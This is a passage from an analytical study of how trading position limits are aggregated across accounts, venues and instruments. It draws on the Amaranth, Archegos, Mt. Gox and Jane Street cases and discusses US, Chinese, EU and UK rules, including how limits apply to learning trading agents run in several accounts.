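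Before the relief, the investor with fifteen funds would have breached the limit regardless of how the holdings came about. Now someone has to show that the investor chose the funds to get around the limit. The change protects people who happen to own several funds that track the same index and may have no way of knowing how much corn each one holds. It also makes the investor's purpose relevant again, after the Hunt decision had kept purpose out of position limits.

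### China's test of actual control

China's futures exchanges look at who has the power to decide an account's trades, whether that power comes from managing the account, using it or benefiting from it. Ownership is evidence of that power, but a 10 percent stake does not settle the question as it does in the United States. A passive investor with a 15 percent stake would therefore have to add the position under the American rule but probably not under the Chinese one. The two tests give the same result for Yishidun's borrowed accounts and for the Hunt children's.

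The 2022 futures law, 全国人大常委会's *中华人民共和国期货和衍生品法* (2022), requires traders to report relationships of actual control, and it also covers trading outside China that disrupts Chinese markets and harms traders in China. Through these reports, the exchange can identify linked accounts before a violation occurs. But a trader who wants to hide linked accounts will not report them, so the exchange still has to find undeclared groups itself.

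Regulators often apply the idea of actual control to share trading. *操纵证券市场行为的行政监管实务解析（上）* (何, 高 and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, 2026) counts 211 published penalties for manipulating Chinese securities between 2016 and 2025. In 126 of them, someone had traded between accounts that they actually controlled, usually to make a share look more actively traded than it was. In one case the regulator held the people who decided on the trades responsible. It excused the company's finance staff, who had moved the money without knowing what it was for, and employees who had set up investment products on a manager's instructions.

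These cases took an average of 1,435 days, or almost four years, from the first act of manipulation to the penalty, including the time before anyone noticed. Two thirds took more than three years. Yishidun made its 389 million yuan in five weeks, so regulators who apply a test only afterwards can punish such a firm but can't protect the market from it.

### One trained model in many accounts

Both tests were written with people in mind, but they easily cover the simplest arrangement of learning agents. Suppose a firm trains one model and runs it in ten of its own accounts. The firm controls all ten, so it must aggregate them, even if a program picks each trade and nobody meant to exceed a limit. The no-action relief does not exempt the firm, because it narrowed the identical-strategy rule but not the control test.

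The same goes for an adviser who runs one model in fifty customers' accounts under powers of attorney. Each account may be small, but the adviser directs the trading in all fifty and has to count them together. A 2025 Indian case against the trading firm Jane Street, which used several companies in one group, raised a similar question about who the trader is.

Training the programs separately does not change the result if one firm owns them all, because they still trade on its behalf. The firm could hardly present each program as an independent account controller. That exemption is for outside people or companies that make their own decisions, and the firm can retrain or switch off its programs whenever it likes.

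### Copies in sister companies

The rules are less clear when different companies run the copies. Suppose a parent owns two trading companies, each running its own agent, and claims the exemption for owned companies. The exemption requires the agents to be "separately developed and independent". They seem to meet this condition easily if each company wrote its own code and trained on its own data. It is doubtful that they meet it if both companies started with the parent's model and trained it further for a few months, though that might depend on how much the extra training changed the agents' trading.

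When the CFTC wrote the condition, it considered shared software and did not expect the condition to stop an owner and its company from both using an off-the-shelf system from an outside supplier. It was concerned about companies that know they are using the same system and know each other's trading parameters, because they could then coordinate indirectly. That is a sensible line for conventional algorithms, whose parameters are settings a person chose, such as the price at which to start buying. A learning agent's parameters are thousands or millions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can read a strategy from them. Two companies could run nearly the same agent without either knowing the other's parameters in any ordinary sense.

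Knowledge is also harder to define. If the parent trains both agents on the pooled trading records of the two companies, each agent's behaviour depends partly on the other company's past trades, although no employee has looked at them. A lawyer could argue either way on whether this breaks the first condition, and the rule gives little help. The best evidence would come from giving both agents the same market data and counting how often they choose the same trade. Agreement of 95 percent would be hard to reconcile with independence, whatever the companies' written procedures.

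Giving each agent the firm's total is also in tension with the exemption, which forbids an agent from observing a sister company's position. An agent can reliably respect a combined limit only if its state includes the combined position. A group therefore has to choose between sharing positions and counting everything as one trader, or keeping its companies apart and giving each its own limit. The dangerous arrangement is for the companies to share a model, and so trade alike, while claiming the separate limits meant for companies that do not.

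### One vendor's model, many customers

Suppose a software company sells the same trained model to ten unrelated customers. The American rule counts their positions together only if someone controls all of them or they have an agreement. The identical-strategy rule would not combine the positions either, even without the staff relief, because it applies to one person who holds or controls several accounts, and here ten people hold one account each.

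Whether the vendor controls the trading depends on the service. If customers install the model on their own computers, decide how much money to give it and can change its settings, each customer is in control. If the vendor runs the model itself and sends the orders under a power of attorney, the vendor is in control and must add all ten accounts together. Many services could fall between these two, such as one where the customer runs the program on its own machine but the vendor replaces the model every night with a retrained one. The vendor then decides how the program trades without sending any orders, and the customer can stop the program but doesn't know what it will do the next day. The phrase "directly or indirectly controls" might cover this vendor, and it would be risky for either side to assume that it does not.

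The agreement test is no easier to apply. Buying the same product is not an agreement to trade together, but an implied understanding would be much easier to argue if the vendor advertised that its customers move prices by acting at the same moment, and people signed up for that reason. Programs that learn to respond to each other, like the market makers Cartea and colleagues studied, are a stranger case, because the statute concerns understandings between persons and the programs' owners might have none.

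刘 argues that, under the Chinese criminal offence, several institutions with similar strategies that all sell into a falling market do not commit manipulation, provided each decides independently and none abuses a dominant position. 刘 accepts that such selling can push prices away from fundamental value. To establish intent in other cases, the article proposes looking first for abnormal trading and then at the program's design, for example whether it contains a module for disturbing the market or settings that go beyond a reasonable need to hedge. Investigators could use this test on hand-written code, but a trained model may have no such module, and the nearest equivalent is the reward formula.

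That leaves a gap, because prices respond to the combined order, whoever sends it. In the earlier two-venue market, each contract bought raises the price by 1 cent, and an agent that forecasts a rise of 300 cents buys 300 contracts when it trades alone. Suppose ten customers have the same model and the same forecast, all pay the same average price, and each is capped at 100 contracts. If each customer's program maximizes its own profit given what the others buy, it buys about 55 contracts, well under its cap. Together they buy about 545 and push the price 245 cents past the value they forecast. A single firm running all ten accounts would stop at 300 contracts, because it would bear the whole cost of its own price impact.

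The law should not treat every vendor's customers as one trader. They cannot see each other's positions, so they could not comply with a joint limit, and one customer could use up the room the others needed. Only the vendor knows how many copies are trading. A more practical rule might require it to report that number, and the amount of money behind the copies, to the exchange. The exchange could then watch the combined position without making any one customer answerable for the rest.

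### Accounts without a verified identity

All of these tests depend on someone being able to connect an account with a person. Ordinary brokers record who opened each account, so names can come out later even if the other side of the trade never knew them. In July 2026, Caixin's *Over 310 Accounts Unmasked in U.S. Insider Trading Suit* (2026) reported on a lawsuit by two market makers, Susquehanna and Citadel Securities, seeking more than $137 million. They allege that a network of anonymous investors used leaked information to buy put options on two Chinese brokerages shortly before a regulatory crackdown in May. The allegations are unproven and concern inside information, not position limits, but the number of accounts, over 310, suggests how much tracing a lawsuit can require even where records exist.

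Some crypto exchanges have let people trade without verifying their identity. On a decentralised exchange, which runs as software on a blockchain, an account is just an address. Anyone can create as many addresses as they like at almost no cost, so a cap on each account does not limit what one trader can hold.

The best-documented example of a program buying through many such accounts is from Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that dominated bitcoin trading in 2013. Neil Gandal and colleagues analysed its leaked records in a 2018 paper and found 49 accounts that traded one after another. Each quickly bought about $2.5 million of bitcoin and then stopped, and none sold. Bitcoin's price rose from about $150 to more than $1,000 in two months, and Gandal and colleagues concluded that suspicious trading on the exchange had probably caused the rise.

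A single account showed a purchase of $2.5 million, but the whole series came to more than $100 million. Mark Karpelès, who ran Mt. Gox, later told a Tokyo court that the exchange itself had operated the program, so before the leak only the buyer could have added up the accounts. An identity check by the exchange would not have helped, which is a good reason for a regulator to have its own access to the records.

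Where nobody verifies identities, investigators have to rely on signs such as money from a common source, matching trade sizes and matching times. In the Hunt case, no single piece of this kind of evidence was conclusive, but the combination was telling. Public blockchains make the flow of money fairly easy to follow, but a careful trader can fund each address separately and vary the timing. Unrelated customers using copies of one vendor's model would also produce false matches by trading the same amounts at the same moments.

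An exchange can still use limits that need no names. Any limit that splitting cannot defeat must depend on a total, and without identities the only reliable total is the whole market's. The exchange can cap the number of contracts open across all accounts, though once somebody fills the cap, it also stops honest traders. It can also charge every position the same percentage deposit. A deposit that rises with the size of each account's position, say from 5 percent to 20 percent, protects well against large traders if the exchange knows who they are, but otherwise a trader can divide a large position among a hundred addresses and pay 5 percent on all of it. Law360's *CFTC Floats Framework For Crypto Cos. Offering Leverage* reports that the CFTC has asked for comments on a plan to regulate leveraged crypto trading. The effectiveness of any position limit in such a framework would depend on how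 well exchanges know their customers.

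## Venues and brokers that each see part of a position

An exchange can check every customer's identity and still not know a customer's total position, because the customer may hold part of it on another exchange or with a bank. In the earlier two-venue example, an agent capped on one venue bought the remainder on the other. The American hedge fund Amaranth Advisors did much the same with natural gas in 2006, although people rather than a learning agent made its decisions.

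### How Amaranth's position grew

The fullest account is *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), for which staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined millions of trading records from two exchanges. The New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), now part of CME Group, listed the main American natural gas future, which ends in delivery. The Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) ran an electronic market in a cash-settled swap whose payout depended on the NYMEX price. Each contract covered 10,000 units of gas (a unit is a million British thermal units), so a one-cent change in the price per unit was worth $100 per contract on either exchange.

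Traders used NYMEX and ICE interchangeably, but the law treated them differently. NYMEX had to monitor its traders' positions and could order them to cut back. A law passed in 2000 exempted electronic energy markets such as ICE from most oversight, and ICE had no position limits.

Amaranth, an $8 billion fund, bought gas for delivery in winter and sold gas for delivery in other months, betting that the gap between the two prices would widen. At times it held 40 percent of all outstanding NYMEX contracts for the coming winter. It held as many as 100,000 contracts for a single delivery month, equal to about 5 percent of the gas the United States uses in a year. Although supply and demand hardly changed, the gap between the prices for March and April 2007 fell from nearly $2.50 in July 2006 to below 60 cents in September, when the fund collapsed.

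### Accountability levels

NYMEX had a fixed limit of 1,000 gas contracts, but it applied only in the last three days of trading in each delivery month. Before that, the exchange relied on accountability levels, the review triggers that CME Group still uses. The process had three steps:

1. A trader's net position on NYMEX passed 12,000 contracts, either in one delivery month or across all of them.
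2. The exchange's staff compared the position with the total number of contracts outstanding (the open interest), and looked at offsetting positions and the time left before expiry.
3. The staff either raised the trader's level for a time or told the trader to reduce the position.

A review can take account of how many contracts are outstanding and how soon they expire, which a single number does not reflect. A position of 12,000 contracts is alarming when only 20,000 are outstanding and the contract month is about to expire, but much less so when 100,000 are outstanding and expiry is months away.

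Amaranth exceeded its levels in almost every month of 2006, and NYMEX repeatedly raised them. One level stood at 25,000 by April, and in June an official recommended 40,000. Amaranth also broke the fixed limit that applied near expiry, even though an exemption had raised it to 2,500, and received two warning letters.

The outcome of each review depended on which positions the staff used to calculate Amaranth's share. In June, Amaranth held 46 percent of the August futures, but only 22 percent of the NYMEX total once the staff also counted options and swaps. NYMEX did not order a reduction.

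Both percentages left out ICE. When NYMEX reviewed the fund again on July 24, Amaranth's positions were as follows, with short positions as negative numbers:

| Delivery month | On NYMEX | On ICE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | −54,074 | −16,879 | −70,953 |
| October 2006 | +24,136 | −21,881 | +2,255 |
| January 2007 | +48,692 | +25,605 | +74,297 |

NYMEX's information left out about a quarter of the September position and a third of the January one. For October, it overstated the position. Amaranth appeared to be long 24,136 contracts, but its ICE position offset nearly all of them. Adding up positions across venues can therefore show that a trader's position is smaller than it appeared, as well as larger.

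### Four days in August

On August 4, NYMEX calculated that Amaranth held 51 percent of the September futures, which would expire at the end of the month. On August 8 its staff told the fund's compliance officer, Michael Carrieri, to start reducing the position, and said they were generally comfortable with no more than about a third of the market. Amaranth's short positions in NYMEX futures then changed like this:

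| Date | September contracts | October contracts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | 53,979 | 47,995 | 101,974 |
| August 8 | 48,600 | 55,650 | 104,250 |
| August 9 | 24,290 | 73,210 | 97,500 |
| August 10 | 24,277 | 63,994 | 88,271 |

Between August 7 and August 9, the September position fell by 29,689 contracts and the October position rose by 25,215. The traders had rolled over most of the reduction, closing September contracts and opening the same position in October. NYMEX warned against this on August 9, and Carrieri replied that the fund had thought the exchange was worried only about the nearest month. On August 10 the exchange's chief regulatory officer told Carrieri that Amaranth's share of the October futures, by then 63 percent, was unacceptable and had to come down immediately. By August 11 the September position was down to about 22,000 contracts, or 29 percent of the market,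 and NYMEX said it was comfortable.

Amaranth had obeyed every instruction, but over the same days it increased its September and October positions on ICE, so its overall position did not shrink. The fund's lead gas trader, Brian Hunter, had explained in a message in April why ICE was attractive: "there are no expiration limits like Nymex clearing."

Amaranth's short position in September contracts across both exchanges grew again, from 56,423 on August 21 to 104,707 on August 29, the last day of trading. Most of these contracts were on ICE, where the 1,000-contract limit did not apply. On August 28 alone, Amaranth sold more than 37,000 on ICE's electronic market, over a quarter of that day's combined trading in the contract on the two exchanges. Because the swaps paid out according to NYMEX's final price, each one-cent drop in that price was worth about $10 million to the fund.

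The September price fell from nearly $8 to less than $7 that week. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not determine how much of the fall Amaranth caused, because the price of physical gas was falling too. The gap between the October and September prices is better evidence of Amaranth's effect. It was normally 7 or 8 cents but jumped to more than 35 cents on August 28, and traders who dealt in both contracts knew of no change in supply or demand that would explain the jump.

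By then the clearing firm was holding $2 billion of the fund's money as margin, and the price gaps the fund had bet on were narrowing. The fund lost more than $2 billion by the middle of September and had to sell everything. In 2009 it paid $7.5 million to settle CFTC charges of attempted manipulation, but these concerned heavy selling in the closing minutes of trading earlier in 2006, not the move to ICE, which had broken no rule.

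A learning agent that traded both contracts could easily make the same move if an action mask enforced NYMEX's order. Amaranth is a single case, but it is the closest thing to a real-world test of the prediction that capping one of two linked venues moves trading without reducing it.

### Who could have added it up

The heads of both exchanges testified to the Senate in July 2007. ICE's chief executive gave a substantial defence in *Testimony of Jeffrey C. Sprecher* (2007). He argued that it was unfair to compare ICE's swap with NYMEX's physically settled future, because NYMEX also sold a cash-settled gas swap almost identical to ICE's, which Amaranth traded and which had no position limit either. He added that the CFTC could demand ICE's data at any time, and that NYMEX's rules let the exchange ask traders above an accountability level about their trading elsewhere. NYMEX had instead raised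 Amaranth's levels without asking.

NYMEX's chief executive, James Newsome, answered the first point in *Testimony of Dr. James Newsome* (2007). NYMEX's swap had no fixed limit, but the exchange converted swap positions into futures and counted them towards its accountability levels. Positions in ICE's swap did not count towards any limit or accountability level. The two companies were competitors and shared no information, and the CFTC did not receive regular data from ICE at the time. A shift from one exchange to the other was therefore, in Newsome's words, "undetectable both by NYMEX and the CFTC".

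Newsome also accepted that NYMEX could request information about positions above the levels, so "undetectable" is too strong. Sprecher is right that nobody asked. But a power to ask is a poor substitute for a daily report because staff have to suspect something before they use it, and on August 11 NYMEX's staff believed they had solved the problem. Even if the CFTC had known the total, it would have had no authority to make Amaranth reduce its holdings on ICE.

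Sprecher also argued that cash-settled contracts need no limits, because their holders cannot demand delivery and so cannot corner the supply. But cornering the supply is only one way to move a price. Traders ran programs that bought on whichever exchange was cheaper, and Newsome reported that the two prices usually stayed within about a cent of each other. Heavy selling on ICE therefore pushed down the NYMEX price almost at once.

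NYMEX then tried to fix the problem alone. From February 2007, anyone who wanted to hold more than 1,000 contracts going into the last day of trading had to show the exchange all positions linked to the final price, wherever they were held. Over the next five expiries, only two traders did so, and others cut their NYMEX positions to avoid disclosing. Average volume in the last half hour was 14,048 contracts, down 39 percent from 23,165 in the same months of 2006. Newsome presumed that the trading had moved to unregulated venues. Gas prices were also calmer that year, which may explain part of the fall, but the risk of losing that much volume gives any exchange a strong reason not to require such disclosure alone.

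### What Congress changed

Congress closed much of the gap in the 2008 farm bill, which created the category of "significant price discovery contract" for contracts on exempt electronic markets that help to set prices elsewhere. To decide whether a contract qualifies, the CFTC considers whether its price is tied to an exchange's contract, whether traders arbitrage between the two, whether other deals use it as a reference, and how heavily it trades. A market that lists one must monitor trading and adopt position limits or accountability levels, and its large traders must report their positions. The CFTC put ICE's main gas swap in this category in 2009.

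The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the exempt category and required the CFTC to limit positions across exchanges and swaps together, which the agency did in a 2020 rule. ICE had turned its energy swaps into futures in 2012, so the CFTC now gets daily reports of large gas positions from both exchanges.

A trader who repeated Amaranth's final week would break today's limits by a wide margin, since even the largest total allowed near expiry, 30,000 contracts, is less than a third of what Amaranth held. But outside the spot month, the CFTC's own limits cover only nine agricultural commodities, so Amaranth's 74,297 January gas contracts would again fall under accountability levels. Unlike in 2006, a regulator can now add together the positions on the two exchanges before anyone decides whether the total is too large.

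### Archegos and its banks

Nobody had a comparable view of share swaps in March 2021, when Archegos Capital Management failed. Archegos was the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, which means it invested his family's money. Its positions were mostly total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss plus a financing charge. The bank usually buys the share itself as a hedge, so the client's bet moves the price much as a direct purchase would.

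Hwang held similar swaps with many banks, including Credit Suisse, Nomura, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Goldman Sachs. According to the SEC's 2022 complaint, Archegos's own money grew from about $1.5 billion in March 2020 to more than $36 billion a year later, and its exposure grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion. Its exposure to the media company ViacomCBS came to more than half of the freely traded shares.

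Each bank knew the size of its own swaps and had to rely on Archegos to tell it about the rest. Suppose a client wants exposure to 50 million shares of a company and divides it equally among ten banks. Each bank buys 5 million shares as a hedge and plans to be able to sell them if the client fails. But all ten would sell at once. By the square-root law, selling ten times as many shares moves the price about 3.2 times as far, though sales this large would be well outside the range in which anyone has tested the law.

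In late March 2021 ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares, and its share price fell by more than half within a week. Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more margin. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's 2021 report for Credit Suisse's board, Archegos told the banks on a joint call on March 25 that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. The banks then raced to sell. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley $0.9 billion and UBS a little less. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion.

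Fragmented information is only part of the explanation. According to the Paul, Weiss report, Credit Suisse also ignored what it did know. During 2020, its own measure of its possible loss on Archegos reached more than ten times the limit it had set, and it kept accepting thin margins. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, partly for misleading the banks about what he held, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison. NYMEX made the mistake of not asking about the rest of the position, whereas the banks asked and Archegos gave them false answers. Reports about a customer's total have to come from the other venues and dealers if they are to work against a customer who lies.

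Since November 2021, dealers have had to report each swap on a single share to a data repository that the SEC can search. The SEC had planned this requirement for years before Archegos, but it took effect too late to reveal the fund's positions. In December 2021 the SEC also proposed Rule 10B-1, under which anyone with a large swap position would have had to publish it by the next business day. For swaps on shares, the threshold would have been $300 million or 5 percent of the company, whichever was lower, counting shares that the holder owned outright. Investors objected that publication would expose their strategies to competitors, the same worry that kept German short sellers below the disclosure level. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

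The SEC can therefore reconstruct a position like Archegos's today if its staff look for it, but a bank still cannot, because the repository does not show one dealer the names of another dealer's clients. Banks are best placed to stop such a position because they decide how much to lend, yet they still rely on what the client tells them about its positions at other dealers.

### American data on shares and options

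The older of the SEC's two tools for ordinary share trading is the large-trader identifier. Anyone who directs trades of 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times those amounts in a month, must register with the SEC and give their assigned number to every broker they use. The thresholds apply to combined trading across all the accounts a person or firm controls, directly or through others, so splitting trades among brokers does not avoid them. The SEC can then ask brokers for all trades made under that number. The replies cover only completed trades, so they omit the canceled orders needed to detect spoofing.

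Exchanges and brokers report every order in American shares and listed options to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), along with each change, cancellation and trade. CAT links these records into a full history of each order. It also gives each customer a code, which lets a regulator follow one customer's trading across brokers and exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls it the only source of order-level data across markets.

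The dispute over its scope is mostly about privacy. The American Securities Association, a group of regional brokers, calls the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". In January 2026 the SEC approved removing names, addresses and years of birth, which regulators must now get from brokers case by case. The loss matters little for adding up positions, because regulators only need to know that two accounts have the same customer, and the customer code shows that. The code doesn't help with borrowed accounts. The 27 accounts in the Yishidun case were in different names and would presumably have had different codes, and regulators would take longer to find the links between them without names in the database.

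The cost of the consolidated audit trail is also disputed. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, is about $156 million. The planners had expected about 15 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. In July 2025 a federal court threw out the plan for dividing the cost but put its decision on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC then cut the running costs, partly by keeping data for less time, as XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports.

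On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take the system over. Under the plan, described in Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026), exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now, but directly to the SEC or a body it chooses, and Congress would pay. Both critics and defenders of the database had asked for something like this. The brokers' association SIFMA, in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, wanted the SEC to fund the database from its own budget. FINRA (2026), which uses the data to supervise brokers, told the SEC that a consolidated trail is essential to market oversight. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives January 25, 2027 as the deadline for comments and lists the exchanges' future access to the data among the open questions. An exchange that lost access would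 again see only its own market, as NYMEX did.

Whatever the SEC decides, the audit trail will cover only shares and listed options. The CFTC regulates futures, and most swaps fall under one agency or the other depending on what they track. The CFTC receives daily reports of large futures positions, but it now collects less information on swaps. In July 2026 it dropped a set of Dodd-Frank Act reporting requirements for swaps on physical commodities, according to Traders Magazine's *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026). Dealers separately report individual swaps to data repositories, but the CFTC has to rebuild a trader's position from those records, which takes more work than reading a position report.

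### European transaction reports

In the European Union, investment firms have reported their trades to a national regulator since 2007, and in much more detail since 2018. Firms must report each trade by the end of the next working day and identify the buyer and seller with codes that are the same at every firm and venue. National regulators pass the reports to one another, so a German supervisor can add up one investor's trades in a share across Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam.

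The reports also have a field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. If a firm gave each of its learning agents a separate code, its regulator could calculate both the firm's total and each agent's share. If the firm used one code for all its agents, the regulator could calculate only the total.

Like the American large-trader data, transaction reports leave out orders that never trade. Venues keep records of those orders, but until recently a regulator had to request foreign venues' records from its counterparts abroad one case at a time. A 2024 amendment to the EU's market abuse rules requires the regulators of venues with significant cross-border trading to set up a system for exchanging order data continuously. ESMA advised the European Commission in 2025 on how to decide which venues those are. Until that system is running, if an agent placed misleading orders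 in Paris to profit in Frankfurt, the French and German regulators would each have only part of the evidence.

The UK kept the EU's reporting rules when it left and is now trimming them. Asset Servicing Times' *FCA introduces new MiFIR rules to cut reporting costs by £100m* gives April 3, 2028 as the date the changes take effect.

### Limits run by the trading venue

Britain has also changed who sets limits on commodities. In the EU, a national regulator sets them, and a trader's total includes private, or over-the-counter, contracts that are economically equivalent to the exchange's. In the UK, responsibility passed from the FCA to the trading venues on July 6, 2026, because, according to the FCA's *Reforming the commodity derivatives regulatory framework* (2025), venues are closest to their markets. UK limits now apply only to 14 "critical" contracts and those related to them, and over-the-counter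 contracts no longer count towards them.

Six of the 14 critical contracts are for metals and trade on the London Metal Exchange (LME). The other eight, including Brent crude, UK natural gas and cocoa, trade on ICE's London exchange. Since each contract has one main British venue, a trader cannot repeat Amaranth's move by switching between London exchanges. The FCA has also tried to stop traders from using substitute contracts within a venue. Options, smaller versions and spreads based on a critical contract automatically count towards its limit, and the venue must consider adding any other contract that traders could use to get round it. The FCA reviewed each venue's plans in advance and will receive yearly reports on how they work.

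The bigger weakness is in private contracts, which an exchange may not see. In early 2022 the Chinese metals group Tsingshan had a short position of roughly 150,000 tonnes of nickel, most of it in private deals with banks, and the LME knew only about the smaller part. When the price rose, the banks demanded more margin and short sellers rushed to buy. On March 8 the price passed $100,000 a tonne, about twice the previous day's close, and the LME suspended trading and cancelled that day's trades. It later began to require weekly reports of over-the-counter positions in all its metals.

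The FCA first proposed that all venues should collect data on over-the-counter positions in set circumstances, for instance when a trader passed an accountability threshold. Many firms objected to the cost and warned that business would go abroad. The final rules require every venue to have the power to obtain this data but let the venue decide when to use it, subject to the FCA's approval. The Treasury has promised the FCA a stronger power to order such reporting itself.

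This partly reopens the gap. The British venues have a clear duty to consider outside positions and a regulator checking whether they do, and NYMEX had neither in 2006. But nobody now limits a trader's combined exchange and private contracts, and the venue that decides whether to ask about the private ones may lose trading by asking. NYMEX's experience in 2007 suggests how large that loss can be. The objections to the FCA's first proposal show that traders still dislike such questions.

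Traders can also avoid a limit by trading abroad. ICE's London contract on West Texas Intermediate, the main American crude oil, settles in cash against a NYMEX price, as its gas swap did in 2006. The CFTC can count such linked foreign contracts towards its own limits if the exchange gives traders in the United States direct access. Dutch gas is less well covered. The main market is ICE's exchange in the Netherlands, but ICE opened a copy of the contract in London in 2023, while an EU cap on gas prices was in force. The FCA left the London copy off its list because it was small and thinly traded. That is a weak reason for leaving out a substitute, since its volume before a limit binds is a poor guide to its volume afterwards, and traders can move large positions quickly, as Amaranth did when it moved tens of thousands of contracts in days.

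Industry opinion favours the UK's approach of letting trading venues set position limits. Tunstead (2026) reports in *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* that the German energy company RWE has urged the EU to do the same. Mondaq's *FCA publishes policy statement on UK's commodity derivatives regulatory framework reform* expects the UK rules to give traders there a slight competitive advantage, because they can take riskier positions. If the EU follows the UK for that reason, each side will find it harder to tighten its rules without losing business to the other.

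Venues can reasonably set position limits, since they know their markets and can change a limit faster than a regulator can. The regulator should collect the data on private contracts, because it does not lose customers by asking and can combine reports from several venues. Under the current British rules, it will be important to watch how often venues use their power to ask for this data. Their first annual reports to the FCA, for the year to June 30, 2027, are due in the third quarter of 2027.

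## Shares, futures, options and swaps on the same underlying

A regulator that receives reports from every venue and dealer still has to convert the positions into a common unit before adding them up. A trader who expects natural gas prices to rise might hold 900 futures, 1,800 options and a swap on 9 million units of gas. Separate limits on futures, options and swaps each cover only one of these positions, and the sum of the three numbers does not measure the trader's total exposure.

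### The futures-equivalent sum

The usual common unit is one futures contract. An option's delta is how much its price moves when the price of the underlying moves by one unit. A call with a delta of 0.5 gains 50 cents when the underlying rises by a dollar, so two of these calls gain as much as one future. A put has a negative delta, because it loses value when the underlying rises. A trader's total in futures equivalents is

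*E* = Σ *δ*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ

- *q*ᵢ is the number of contracts of each kind, negative if the trader is short.
- *m*ᵢ is the size of one contract as a multiple of the standard future, so a future of a tenth the size has an *m* of 0.1.
- *δ*ᵢ is the delta, which is 1 for a future and for a swap that pays the change in the price.

Suppose a firm caps each instrument at 1,000 futures equivalents:

| Instrument | Contracts | Size | Delta | Futures equivalents |
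|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures | 900 | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Call options | 1,800 | 1 | 0.5 | 900 |
| Swap on 9 million units | 1 | 900 | 1 | 900 |
| Total | | | | 2,700 |

The trader is within all three caps but holds 2.7 times the intended maximum. In natural gas, a one-cent move is worth $100 per contract, so the trader gains or loses $270,000 for each cent instead of the $100,000 possible at the intended maximum. A learning agent would tend to trade up to all three caps for the same reason that it turns to a second venue.

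The formula is the weighted sum from the discussion of price impact, with *δ* × *m* as the weight, so splitting a position among instruments cannot change the total. For example, buying a call and selling a put at the same strike (the price at which the option lets its holder buy or sell) commits the trader to buy at that price, as a future would. If the call's delta is 0.5 and the put's is −0.5, the bought call and the sold put each add 0.5 to the sum, for a total of 1. A count of contracts would give 2, or 0 if it subtracted the sale from the purchase.

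### Deltas change without a trade

The weights for options are estimates, and they move. In the standard Black–Scholes model, ignoring interest, the delta of a call is

*δ* = N(*d*), where *d* = [ln(*S*/*K*) + *σ*²*T*/2] / (*σ*√*T*)

Here *S* is the price of the underlying, *K* the strike, *σ* the annual volatility and *T* the time to expiry in years. N(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *d*. With a strike of 100 and a volatility of 20 percent, the 1,800 calls are worth this many futures equivalents:

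| Price of the underlying | 30 days to expiry | 1 day to expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 672 | 49 |
| 100 | 920 | 904 |
| 102 | 1,162 | 1,748 |

Because option deltas change, a trader can exceed a limit without trading. Under CME Group's rules, a position over the limit at the close is not a violation if it would have been within the limit using the previous day's deltas.

The opposite problem, undercounting, is more serious. The day before expiry, with the price at 98, the calls count as only 49 contracts, but a price rise of about 4 percent would increase the count to 1,748. A firm can fix this by calculating the sum at several prices, say 5 percent either side of the current one, and applying the limit to the largest result. Cheap options bought as insurance would then use more of the limit.

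The estimate also depends on the volatility that the firm puts into the model. Raising it from 20 to 30 percent turns the 49 contracts into 181. A trader who may choose the model can pick one that gives a smaller total, so the exchange or the firm's risk department should supply the deltas. The deltas also have to be current, because a pre-trade check that uses last night's deltas is adequate a month before expiry but nearly useless on the last afternoon.

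### Long and short positions that cancel

The sum treats linked instruments as perfect substitutes, which they seldom are. A swap may settle on a different day from the future, or on the price at a different pipeline. The resulting error is small when the positions are on the same side of the market but large when they offset each other. Suppose the prices of two contracts have the same volatility and a correlation of 0.9. A trader who is long 900 of each has about as much risk as someone with 1,755 contracts of one, close to the sum of 1,800. A trader who is long 900 of one and short 900 of the other has about as much risk as someone with 402 contracts of one, but the sum is zero. (The figures come from 900 × √(2 ± 2 × 0.9).)

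Netting would be a problem even with perfect correlation, because the two legs trade in different markets and the trader can close them at different times. Suppose a trader buys 5,000 futures and takes an equivalent short position through swaps that settle on the futures price at the close. The net position is zero until the last half hour, when the trader sells all the futures and pushes down the price on which the swaps pay out. The trader is then 5,000 short until the swaps settle.

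A cap on gross exposure would apply to the full 10,000 in this example, but it would also restrict honest hedgers. A market maker who sells options equivalent to 5,000 futures and buys 5,000 futures to offset them has very little risk but the same gross exposure of 10,000. If the gross cap is too tight, the easiest way for the market maker to comply is to hedge less. Gross caps therefore have to be much looser than net ones, and neither kind measures how much a trader buys and sells during the day.

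### SEBI's allegations against Jane Street

A case in India shows how positions in different instruments can work together. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, issued an interim order against four companies in the Jane Street group, an American firm that trades with its own money (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025). SEBI's findings are provisional, and the firm denies them.

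The case mostly concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. Trading in the shares set prices for the much larger market in options on the index. The options expired every week, and on expiry days trading in them far exceeded trading in the shares. On January 17, 2024, the options traded were equivalent to 353 times the value of the shares traded. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest shares.

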